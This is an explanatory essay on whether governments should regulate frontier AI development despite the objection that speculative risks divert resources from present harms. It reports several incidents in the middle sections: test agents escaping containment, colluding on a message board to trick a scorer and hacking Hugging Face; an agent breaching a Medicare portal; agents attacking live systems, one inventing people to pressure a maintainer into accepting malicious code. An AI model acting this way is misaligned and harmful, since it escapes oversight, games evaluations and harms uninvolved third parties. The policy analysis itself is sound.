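# Regulating advanced AI development, and the objection that speculative risks divert resources

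## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, from drafting a contract to writing software, whereas an older AI program might only read X-rays. A few companies build the leading systems. Since 2025 some governments have placed legal duties on those companies, partly to prevent catastrophes that have not happened. Critics object that the duties burden useful research, and that talk of hypothetical disasters distracts from the harm AI already does.

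The underlying question is whether a government may restrict or burden the building of very capable AI to prevent harms nobody has yet seen, if doing so uses resources that could address harms people suffer now. These resources include money, a legislature's limited days in session, and a regulator's limited number of investigators.

### Rules on development and rules on use

Regulation of development places legal duties on those who train and test AI systems, however people later use those systems. Training means running large amounts of data through a model and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. For example, California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California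 SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This kind of trigger, called a compute threshold, applies regardless of the model's intended use. Most of the law's heavier duties fall only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Regulation of use applies to particular applications instead. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill in Congress, the CHATBOT Act, that would stop companies from deploying chatbots that imply they hold a professional licence. The rule would apply to a chatbot that claims to be a doctor whether it runs on a small, cheap model or a frontier model. After SB 53 passed, the law firm ZwillGen (2025) pointed out that American states were working on both kinds of regulation. Some had bills on frontier models, and others had bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment or automated decisions.

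The border between development and use is a bit blurry. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model, which is when use begins, and the law also covers risks from a company's in-house use of its own models. Both duties still belong with development because they bind the developer regardless of what any customer does. Lawmakers still use the distinction in legislation. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 U.S. House bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, would override some state laws on frontier developers but still let states regulate deployment, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

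### The instruments

A government that decides to regulate development still has to decide how hard. From lightest to heaviest, the main instruments are:

- Disclosure: developers must publish how they assess and limit the dangers of their models.
- Incident reports: developers must tell the government when something goes seriously wrong.
- Audits: an independent outsider must check whether developers keep to their duties.
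- Licences: developers must get approval before they release a model, or before they train one.
- A ban or pause: nobody may build a given kind of system, permanently or until stated conditions hold.

California requires disclosure and incident reports, which are due within 15 days of discovering an incident. New York allows 72 hours, under an agreement that Governor Kathy Hochul described in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Neither state requires audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passage, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Illinois requires yearly independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as the notable difference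 between the Illinois law and its two predecessors. The audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed something close to a licence for selling advanced AI models, though not for building them. Their bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would keep a model off the market until it met federal safety criteria, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported. MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligence as a threat to everyone, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* but objects that it would not require companies to disclose anything before training begins or before they use a system internally.

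The best-known call for a ban came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute (2025) publicised a demand to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

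These instruments impose such different burdens that it is nearly useless to be for or against "regulation of AI development" as a whole. Publishing a safety document takes some staff time, while a ban on training gives up whatever benefits the system would have brought. An argument strong enough to justify requiring the document may be far too weak to justify the ban, and an objection that defeats the ban may not apply to the document.

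### Present harms, catastrophic risk and speculative risk

Present harms are those AI is already documented to cause, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and sexual deepfakes (fabricated intimate images of real people). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts worked on, found ample evidence that people use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

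Catastrophic risk is a chance of mass death or comparable damage. Existential risk is the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or future. Legislators need a sharper edge than "mass", and California's definition has become a model for other states. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

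- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition's threshold of fifty casualties is far below extinction, so someone who regards extinction as fantasy could still support the law. The definition also requires a "single incident", which excludes harm that builds up slowly. For example, it would not cover an AI system that wrongly refused loans to a million people, though the total damage might be enormous.

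A speculative risk is one that people infer mainly from argument, models or early signs, because nobody has observed the harm itself. Calling a risk speculative describes the evidence for it and leaves open whether the risk is large, small or nil. Some risks are more speculative than others. Bengio and colleagues had solid real-world evidence for some AI risks but had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for others. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, dealt with risks close to the most speculative end. An analysis for the California Assembly (2024) described its target as catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

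Lawmakers who face such risks must decide when to act, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

### Why "present" does not mean "small"

People on both sides of the debate tend to conflate when an AI harm arises with how large it is. They sort risks into present harms, which they see as real but limited, and future harms, which they see as vast but imaginary. Three cases show that a harm's timing does not determine its size.

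An AI tool that ranks job applicants and marks down those of one race causes a present harm. Each unfair rejection hurts one person, although there may be a great many rejections. Employers were already using AI to guide hiring when Crawford and Calo (2016), two scholars of AI's social effects, surveyed the field in the journal *Nature*. Their evidence of racial bias came from related uses of AI, and they cited a ProPublica investigation which found that software for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants.

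AI help with a pathogen is harder to classify, because the capability exists today but the harm, which could be catastrophic, is inferred. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models that year with extra safeguards, because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. It is much less certain whether such help would enable a novice to make a weapon. The relevant experiments, called uplift studies, compare how well people do a task with AI and with, say, only the internet. For legal and safety reasons, researchers usually have to substitute harmless tasks for the dangerous ones. Earlier studies found little or no effect, and a more recent one found substantial assistance. An attacker would still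 need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill.

Finally, loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require a system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. From evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at a sufficient level. Models have advanced since then. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think the whole scenario is implausible.

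| Case | The AI system | Evidence of the harm | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | In use today | Documented bias in similar tools | One applicant at a time, possibly very many |
| AI help with a pathogen | In use today | Tests and substitute tasks | Mass death |
| Loss of control | More capable than the systems of 2025 | Theory and early signs | Up to extinction |

The pathogen case fits the two-box picture poorly because it combines a present system with a catastrophic harm. So does a biased hiring tool that a company will start selling in two years, which is a future and fairly speculative problem but not a catastrophic one.

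Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found the same confusion in the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which researchers used for four separate things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. All four are matters of degree. Merging them obscures, among other things, the long-run effects of ordinary systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask, for example, whether injustices from algorithms already in use could leave inequalities that nobody can later reverse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further. It considers how AI that exists, or is clearly on its way, might itself add to existential risk, and examines how such AI shifts power among states, technology companies and the public.

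### Justified at all, or the best use of resources?

The debate also conflates two questions. One is whether regulating development is justified, meaning that it does more good than harm compared with not regulating. The other is whether it is the best use of limited attention and money. The opportunity cost of regulating is the value of the best alternative given up.

Suppose a legislative committee has time for one bill. A law on frontier developers would do a net 10 units of good, and a law against AI-assisted fraud would do a net 15. Both laws are justified, but the fraud law is the better use of the committee's time. Showing that a law is justified therefore doesn't show that it should take priority. If the committee later has time for another bill, it should pass the frontier law too.

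The distraction argument claims that concern with speculative AI risks takes attention or resources away from present harms. It is an argument about priority, and much of it depends on the displacement share, which is the fraction of resources spent on speculative risks that would otherwise have gone to present harms. People seldom state this fraction. If a regulator moves five investigators from lending discrimination to frontier models, the share is close to one. If an AI company pays its own staff to write a safety report, the share is probably close to zero, because the company would not otherwise have spent those salaries on fighting discrimination.

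Arguments about whether a risk is real are often arguments about priority. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, who disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the dispute as a disagreement about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now. Two people could also agree on every probability and still rank problems differently for moral reasons, because one of them gives priority to people alive today, or to the worst off.

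### How the dispute arose

Crawford and Calo raised the worry about misdirected resources in print in October 2016, after helping to organise a series of White House workshops on AI. They argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, and they asked governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in studying those systems' social effects. The dispute intensified on 30 May 2023, when the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic,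 but none of Meta's leaders. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement does not mention regulation or rank extinction against the other harms of AI, though the press release called it crucial to address the harms people already feel. Critics answered within weeks that scientists should deal with known harms instead of speculative ones, and some suspected the companies of self-interest. The argument had mostly concerned what researchers and funders should work on, but legislation extended it to how lawmakers should spend their time. SB 53 made California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's governor signed the final version of the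 RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

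## The case for regulating how advanced AI is developed

Governments already impose safety rules on nuclear plants, dams and new drugs without waiting for each builder to have its own disaster. Supporters of the new AI laws argue that frontier models belong on that list. Their case rests on five premises:

1. Developers do not bear the full cost of the accidents they cause.
2. Outsiders cannot see what developers know about the dangers.
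3. Some of the possible harms are permanent.
4. The threat of lawsuits deters too little.
5. Some harms arise before anyone sells a product, so rules on use come too late.

The first four arguments would support strict rules on use about as well as they support rules on development. Only the fifth is specific to development, so much of the case for regulating development, rather than use alone, depends on it. None of the five establishes how strict the rules should be.

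### Accidents that other people pay for

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, as when a factory's waste ruins a fishery downstream. AI development produced a clear example in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned down their usual safeguards so that the test would reveal their full ability. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little human direction. OpenAI intended each agent to stay inside an isolated virtual computer without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls, looked online for the test's answers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

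METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from advanced AI, examined the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their written-out reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, but none of this improved their scores.

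Hugging Face had no say in the decision to run the test. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and several credentials. The company later said five customer datasets were involved, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Its security team had to stop the intrusion and reconstruct what had happened. The burden of preventing such an accident, however, falls on the developer. When OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged its role, it announced stricter controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". AI companies compete largely on speed, so a company that slows down to protect others becomes less competitive and gets only part of the benefit.

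Economists can object that AI's benefits also spill over to outsiders. If a model helps to find a drug, its developer gets part of the value and patients get the rest. A government that charges developers for the harm they do to outsiders, but doesn't pay them for the good, could cause too little AI to be developed. Developers also have selfish reasons to be careful. The agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems too, and customers can switch to competitors.

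The objection is serious when applied to a pause, or to a licence that delays every model. It is much weaker against a duty to keep hacking tests off the internet, because patients lose very little when a company contains its tests properly. Spillover benefits are a reason to subsidise research, which a government can do while still requiring safeguards. Companies also have selfish reasons to be careful, but OpenAI had all of them in July and they weren't enough.

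### What outsiders cannot see

Hugging Face could not have demanded better containment from OpenAI, because it did not know the test existed. Governments, too, can hardly judge whether a developer is careful enough if the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

OpenAI's own chronology shows that knowledge was shared unevenly even inside the company. Agents first left messages for one another during a training run on 12 May. In late May an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 5 July security staff opened an incident after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. They closed one hole, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, but the response's leaders did not know what the other team had seen. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July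 and said so publicly the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives then pressed for details and that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. The report appeared on 26 August.

OpenAI was unusually open in allowing METR and Redwood's investigation, which it did not pay for, but the investigation depended on its consent. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week. The agreed terms excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate, which is what people outside the company would most want to know. According to Xinhua, California's attorney general has since alleged that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed 27 to the public.

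The premise that developers know the most about the danger can also support leaving precautions to them, since regulators who know less may write bad rules.

How much expertise the government needs depends on the kind of rule. Dictating the design of a test environment takes expertise that the government may lack, but requiring developers to report accidents takes far less, and officials learn from each report. METR has asked for something similar, according to The Decoder. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. However, developers can only report what they notice. California's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it may never start for a developer that monitors its agents poorly. A reporting rule probably needs to include a duty to monitor.

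### Harms that nobody can reverse

Trial and error works reasonably well for governing most technologies. A product hurts someone, the maker fixes it, and a court or legislature makes other manufacturers do the same. This works because society survives each error and can compensate most of the victims. It fails for an engineered pathogen that has begun to spread and, almost by definition, for loss of control over an AI system. If governments can't act after the first accident, waiting for proof amounts to not regulating.

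Publishing an AI model can also make an otherwise recoverable mistake permanent. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had led it, and cut off researchers' access. It could do this because it had never released the model. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, anyone could have kept a copy, and OpenAI could not have recalled them all. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including openly available ones, to be comparably good at hacking soon.

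But delay can also cause irreversible harm. If regulation delays a cure by a year, patients may die that year whom the cure would have saved. Critics can add that almost any technology could conceivably lead to a permanent disaster, so if the mere possibility justified restriction, governments would have to restrict nearly everything.

That is a fair complaint against anyone who treats irreversibility as decisive, because the severity of a harm is not evidence of its likelihood. Irreversibility does justify doing more to avoid a given chance of harm, and it favours measures that keep options open, such as preserving the ability to shut a model down. It adds only modest support to an argument based on the July attack, because all the reported damage was of a kind that companies recover from.

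### Why lawsuits may deter too little

If courts could make developers pay for all the harm they caused, the case for a regulator would be weak. Developers would weigh the cost of each precaution against the damage it prevented, and they would have better information than an official has. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the conditions under which liability, or legal responsibility for harm, fails.

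In the model of Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm spends *x* on care. The chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as spending rises, though by less with each extra dollar. An accident does harm *h*. Society does best when the firm minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. The firm should therefore keep spending until one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A firm that has only lawsuits to fear minimises a different sum:

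*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

Here *q* is the chance that a victim sues, *y* is the value of the firm's assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of *h* and *y*, since a firm cannot pay more than it has. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two sums are identical and liability works perfectly. Otherwise the firm takes too little care. Economists, including Shavell, call it the judgment-proof problem when a firm's assets fall short, because a court can order the full payment but can't collect it.

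An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, an accident with its model would do $1 trillion of damage, and a precaution would cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society (1% of $1 trillion) but only $1 billion to the developer, which can lose no more than its $100 billion. If the precaution costs $3 billion, the developer won't buy it, even though society would gain a net $7 billion. If there is only an even chance that anyone would sue successfully, the precaution's value to the developer falls to $500 million.

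A developer with a tenth of the incentive may still take more than a tenth of the care, because it will buy every precaution that pays for itself at the lower stakes, and these may include the most effective ones. But once the damage exceeds $100 billion, the developer has no financial reason to care whether it reaches $1 trillion or $10 trillion. $100 billion is also a generous estimate of what victims could collect, because much of an AI company's value lies in expected profits, which such a disaster would probably wipe out.

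Victims may also fail to sue. Shavell mentions harm that is hard to trace to its source, appears only after many years, or is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. With AI agents, victims may fail to sue simply because they don't know that anything happened.

Regulation has its own defect in the model. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard, suited to the average. Safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous firms too little. Shavell's numerical illustration has firms whose accidents would do anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of damage. If the regulator acts alone, its best standard makes every firm spend $86.12 on care. Whether lawsuits would do better depends on how far the threat has weakened:

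| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool if used alone | Best required spending when firms also face lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70.00 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76.00 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When firms have assets of $80,000, the $70 requirement changes the behaviour only of those whose accidents would do less than about $13,000 of damage, because the fear of lawsuits leads the others to spend more. This is why Shavell generally favours using both tools, with the legal standard as a minimum. When firms have $60,000 and victims sue only half the time, lawsuits don't lead any firm to spend more than the standard requires. Even Shavell's poorest firm could pay for 60% of the worst accident, while the hypothetical AI developer could pay for only 10% of the damage. If anything like the trillion-dollar accident is possible, his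 reasoning supports a substantial minimum standard.

It also suggests that California made an odd choice about which companies must meet some of its minimum standards. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to the developers with the most revenue, which are best able to pay damages. A poorer company with an equally capable model is closer to being judgment-proof, so it has less incentive to be careful. Deterrence doesn't justify sparing small firms the paperwork, though lawmakers may have other good reasons to do so.

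The model's weakness when applied to AI is how much it assumes the regulator knows. Shavell's official cannot see an individual firm's risk, but does know the range of possible harms and how far spending reduces the chance of an accident. Nobody knows either for an AI catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the equivalent of $86.12. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) considers another remedy, a tax on risky activity, which would make up for the lawsuits that victims never bring.

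A tax doesn't solve the problem of ignorance, however, because the state would have to estimate the expected harm to set the rate. It could require firms to isolate tests or report accidents without making that estimate. Sometimes the regulator also knows something that firms don't. Shavell extends the model to a danger common to all firms that only the regulator can measure, and finds that regulation does better than liability when firms badly underestimate the danger. A public body that tests several companies' models might be able to measure such a danger.

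*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. For advanced AI, two of them favour regulation: firms may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and victims may not sue. Developers know more than regulators about the risks, which mostly favours liability. Administrative cost also favours liability, since courts have work to do only after an accident, while inspectors draw salaries every year. Together, these considerations support a few simple duties better than they support a long rulebook.

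### Harm before there is a product

Rules on how AI is used can miss models that developers have not released. OpenAI described the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to evidence from METR and Redwood. A law about chatbots, hiring software or medical advice would not have covered the prototype, because OpenAI had no customers for it.

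The breach of an Australian government website is perhaps more telling, because OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June 2026 the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Like the agents in July, it was running without the safeguards of a public model.

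OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next day. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it, so the Australian government was responsible for part of the delay. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators did not believe the agent had obtained personal information, but that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government.

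A government body has had a similar accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and can switch off their protective filters to do so. From 25 to 28 July, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. They did so in 10 of 122 runs, according to an AISI statement quoted by Cyber Daily, and nearly all of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. Schneier (2026) reports in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the maintainer refused the code. AISI detected the activity through its monitoring on 28 July and published an account on 4 August. AISI (2026) later concluded that the episode was serious, although it caused no real-world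 harm.

Anthropic had found similar cases. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, and dates the company's first disclosure to 30 July. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation. One of them attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. In October it reported that its models had taken further unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and in-house use, and it called the impact minimal.

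Defenders of the companies can point out that most of this happened in tests, which are needed to learn what a model can do. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its hacking exercises unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack something. A law that requires more testing might even cause more such accidents. Some critics go further and argue that stronger defences and existing law are enough to deal with stray agents.

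The Medicare case suggests that the problem isn't limited to hacking tests, since it began with a question about health spending. The obvious remedy is to contain agents properly during training and testing, which are both part of development. Lawmakers still have to decide whether to require this or leave it to each developer. AISI's accident suggests that any such law should also cover public bodies that test AI.

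### What the incidents are evidence for

It is now on record that testing AI models can harm people who never agreed to take part. The evidence on disclosure is more mixed. AISI disclosed its accident publicly a week after detecting it. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of making the connection, but almost two months after its own staff had seen warning signs. Services Australia waited nearly three months.

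This evidence doesn't establish any particular probability of human extinction. Even the measured frequency of misbehaviour depends heavily on how one looks for it. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, with filters off and internet access, while Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached real systems. Neither figure measures how often a small accident would grow into a huge one. The damage was also far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and Greenblatt reports that they seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans.

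The incidents weaken the claim that loss of control is purely theoretical. Bengio and colleagues consider ability, tendency and opportunity necessary for loss of control. In July all three came together on a small scale, in systems that one company was running on its own computers. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". How much further such behaviour could go remains speculative, and experts' estimates differ enormously.

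### The California lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit relies on older, general laws. It accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. The suit is therefore a useful test of whether a government needs special rules on AI development.

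The older laws are working in some ways. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, and the count of more than 80 incidents comes from what OpenAI then acknowledged. Officials elsewhere have also used their existing powers. A coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, which would regulate development under the older laws.

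California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court counted every person OpenAI had misled, and California also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations. But the deception claim depends on OpenAI having made promises about safety, and a developer that promised nothing would be harder to sue on that basis. The nuisance claim requires a court to accept that running dangerous tests endangers the community at large, when the known victims are a handful of organisations.

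Another limit of the lawsuit is its timing. California opened its investigation after a public attack and sued four months after the break-in. The state can try to prevent a repetition only because the first accident was survivable. A court order would also bind only OpenAI. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If he is right, that is a reason to prefer a rule that covers all the major labs.

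## The case against regulating development

Most people who oppose rules on AI development accept that somebody should deal with AI's dangers. They object that lawmakers know too little to write good rules, that the rules aim at the wrong stage, that they cost too much, that large companies will shape them to their own advantage, or that development will move abroad. None of these objections depends on the claim that catastrophic risks draw attention away from present harms, so they would apply even if legislators had unlimited time.

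### Rules that arrive before the evidence

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the pseudonymous engineer and blogger prof serious (2026) makes the objection from ignorance but accepts codes, standards and even criminal penalties where engineers have a credible technical basis for predicting a failure. The objection is to rules based on guesses about what a technology will be able to do. Such rules restrict experiments because of uncertainty, and without the experiments the uncertainty remains. The damage can also outlast a rule's repeal, because companies will have already designed their systems around it.

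Chisholm (2026) argues in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* that rules written in advance tend to guard against the wrong things. Printing, photography, cars and aeroplanes all caused alarm, but many of the feared harms never came, and the real ones were often harms that few people had predicted. Early rules can also sort a new technology into the wrong categories. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk", which puts software that reads scanned forms in the same class as software that refuses claims.

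California's frontier law relies on a guess that a model's danger increases with the amount of computation used to train it. If engineers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, that model will fall below the compute threshold and the law won't cover it.

Prof serious proposes an observatory instead of early rules. This body would have technical expertise and access to data from companies, receive reports of accidents and near misses, and hear from people the technology affects. It would pass its findings to authorities able to order changes to a system or restrict a use. Regulation would then be based on what the observatory learned.

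This is closer to the new state laws than it sounds. An observatory can't learn of near misses unless companies report them, and a company has strong reason to hide an embarrassing one unless the law requires disclosure. California and New York already require incident reports. The objection from ignorance therefore counts heavily against licences and detailed design standards, but hardly at all against a duty to report. Similarly, the worry about blocked experiments applies much more to a ban on training, which would stop researchers from learning what a system does, than to a duty to isolate hacking tests, which would still allow nearly all of those tests.

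"Watch closely and act fast" also assumes that watchers notice in time. OpenAI had its own agents' records, yet it discovered that they had attacked Hugging Face only 69 days after the first message on their improvised board. An outside body would probably be slower. prof serious answers that near misses allow officials to act before anyone suffers. That is right when a disaster gives warning, but the plan doesn't address irreversible harm that comes without warning.

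### Regulating use and building resilience

Other critics object to laws that treat AI as a single thing. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, wants governments to regulate it by application, in medicine, commerce, communications and national security, mainly under existing laws. Chisholm points out that existing fraud, negligence, civil-rights and antitrust laws contain no exemption for AI. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a British Columbia tribunal held the airline negligent and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

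Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, reply that old laws become less effective when governments stretch them to cover new industries. They compare this to patching software in a hurry, where each patch works but makes the next one harder, until somebody has to rebuild the underlying system. American law, they argue, never dealt with the problems of the markets that AI depends on, such as data brokers, cloud computing and app stores. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission whom Lind cites, only partly supports his position. He quotes her as saying that existing law already reaches dangerous products, but the same post says governments "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws".

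Chisholm accepts rules before anyone is hurt if lawmakers identify the danger, show where current law falls short and fit the remedy to that gap. A duty to contain dangerous tests arguably meets those conditions. The events of July 2026 showed the danger, and the weaknesses in California's lawsuit show where current law falls short.

Kapoor and Narayanan give the fullest account of what to do instead of regulating development. Their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They expect it to be transformative, but to spread slowly, over decades, and to remain under human control. They expect most harm to arise during deployment. Since nobody can assess those risks reliably beforehand, they want governments to concentrate on resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt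 to it.

Opponents of regulating development use cybersecurity as their main example of resilience. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and automating their testing, while governments did not restrict computers. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers. For biological weapons, resilience would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

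Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring licences to build models or banning the publication of model weights. In a sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which are hard to build without enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent requirement. The methods are widely known, training keeps getting cheaper, and openly available models trail the best ones by months. A government that wanted to keep AI restricted would therefore have to keep tightening its rules. Restricting AI to a few companies would also create shared weaknesses, like those that let worms spread in the 2000s through the many computers running Microsoft Windows.

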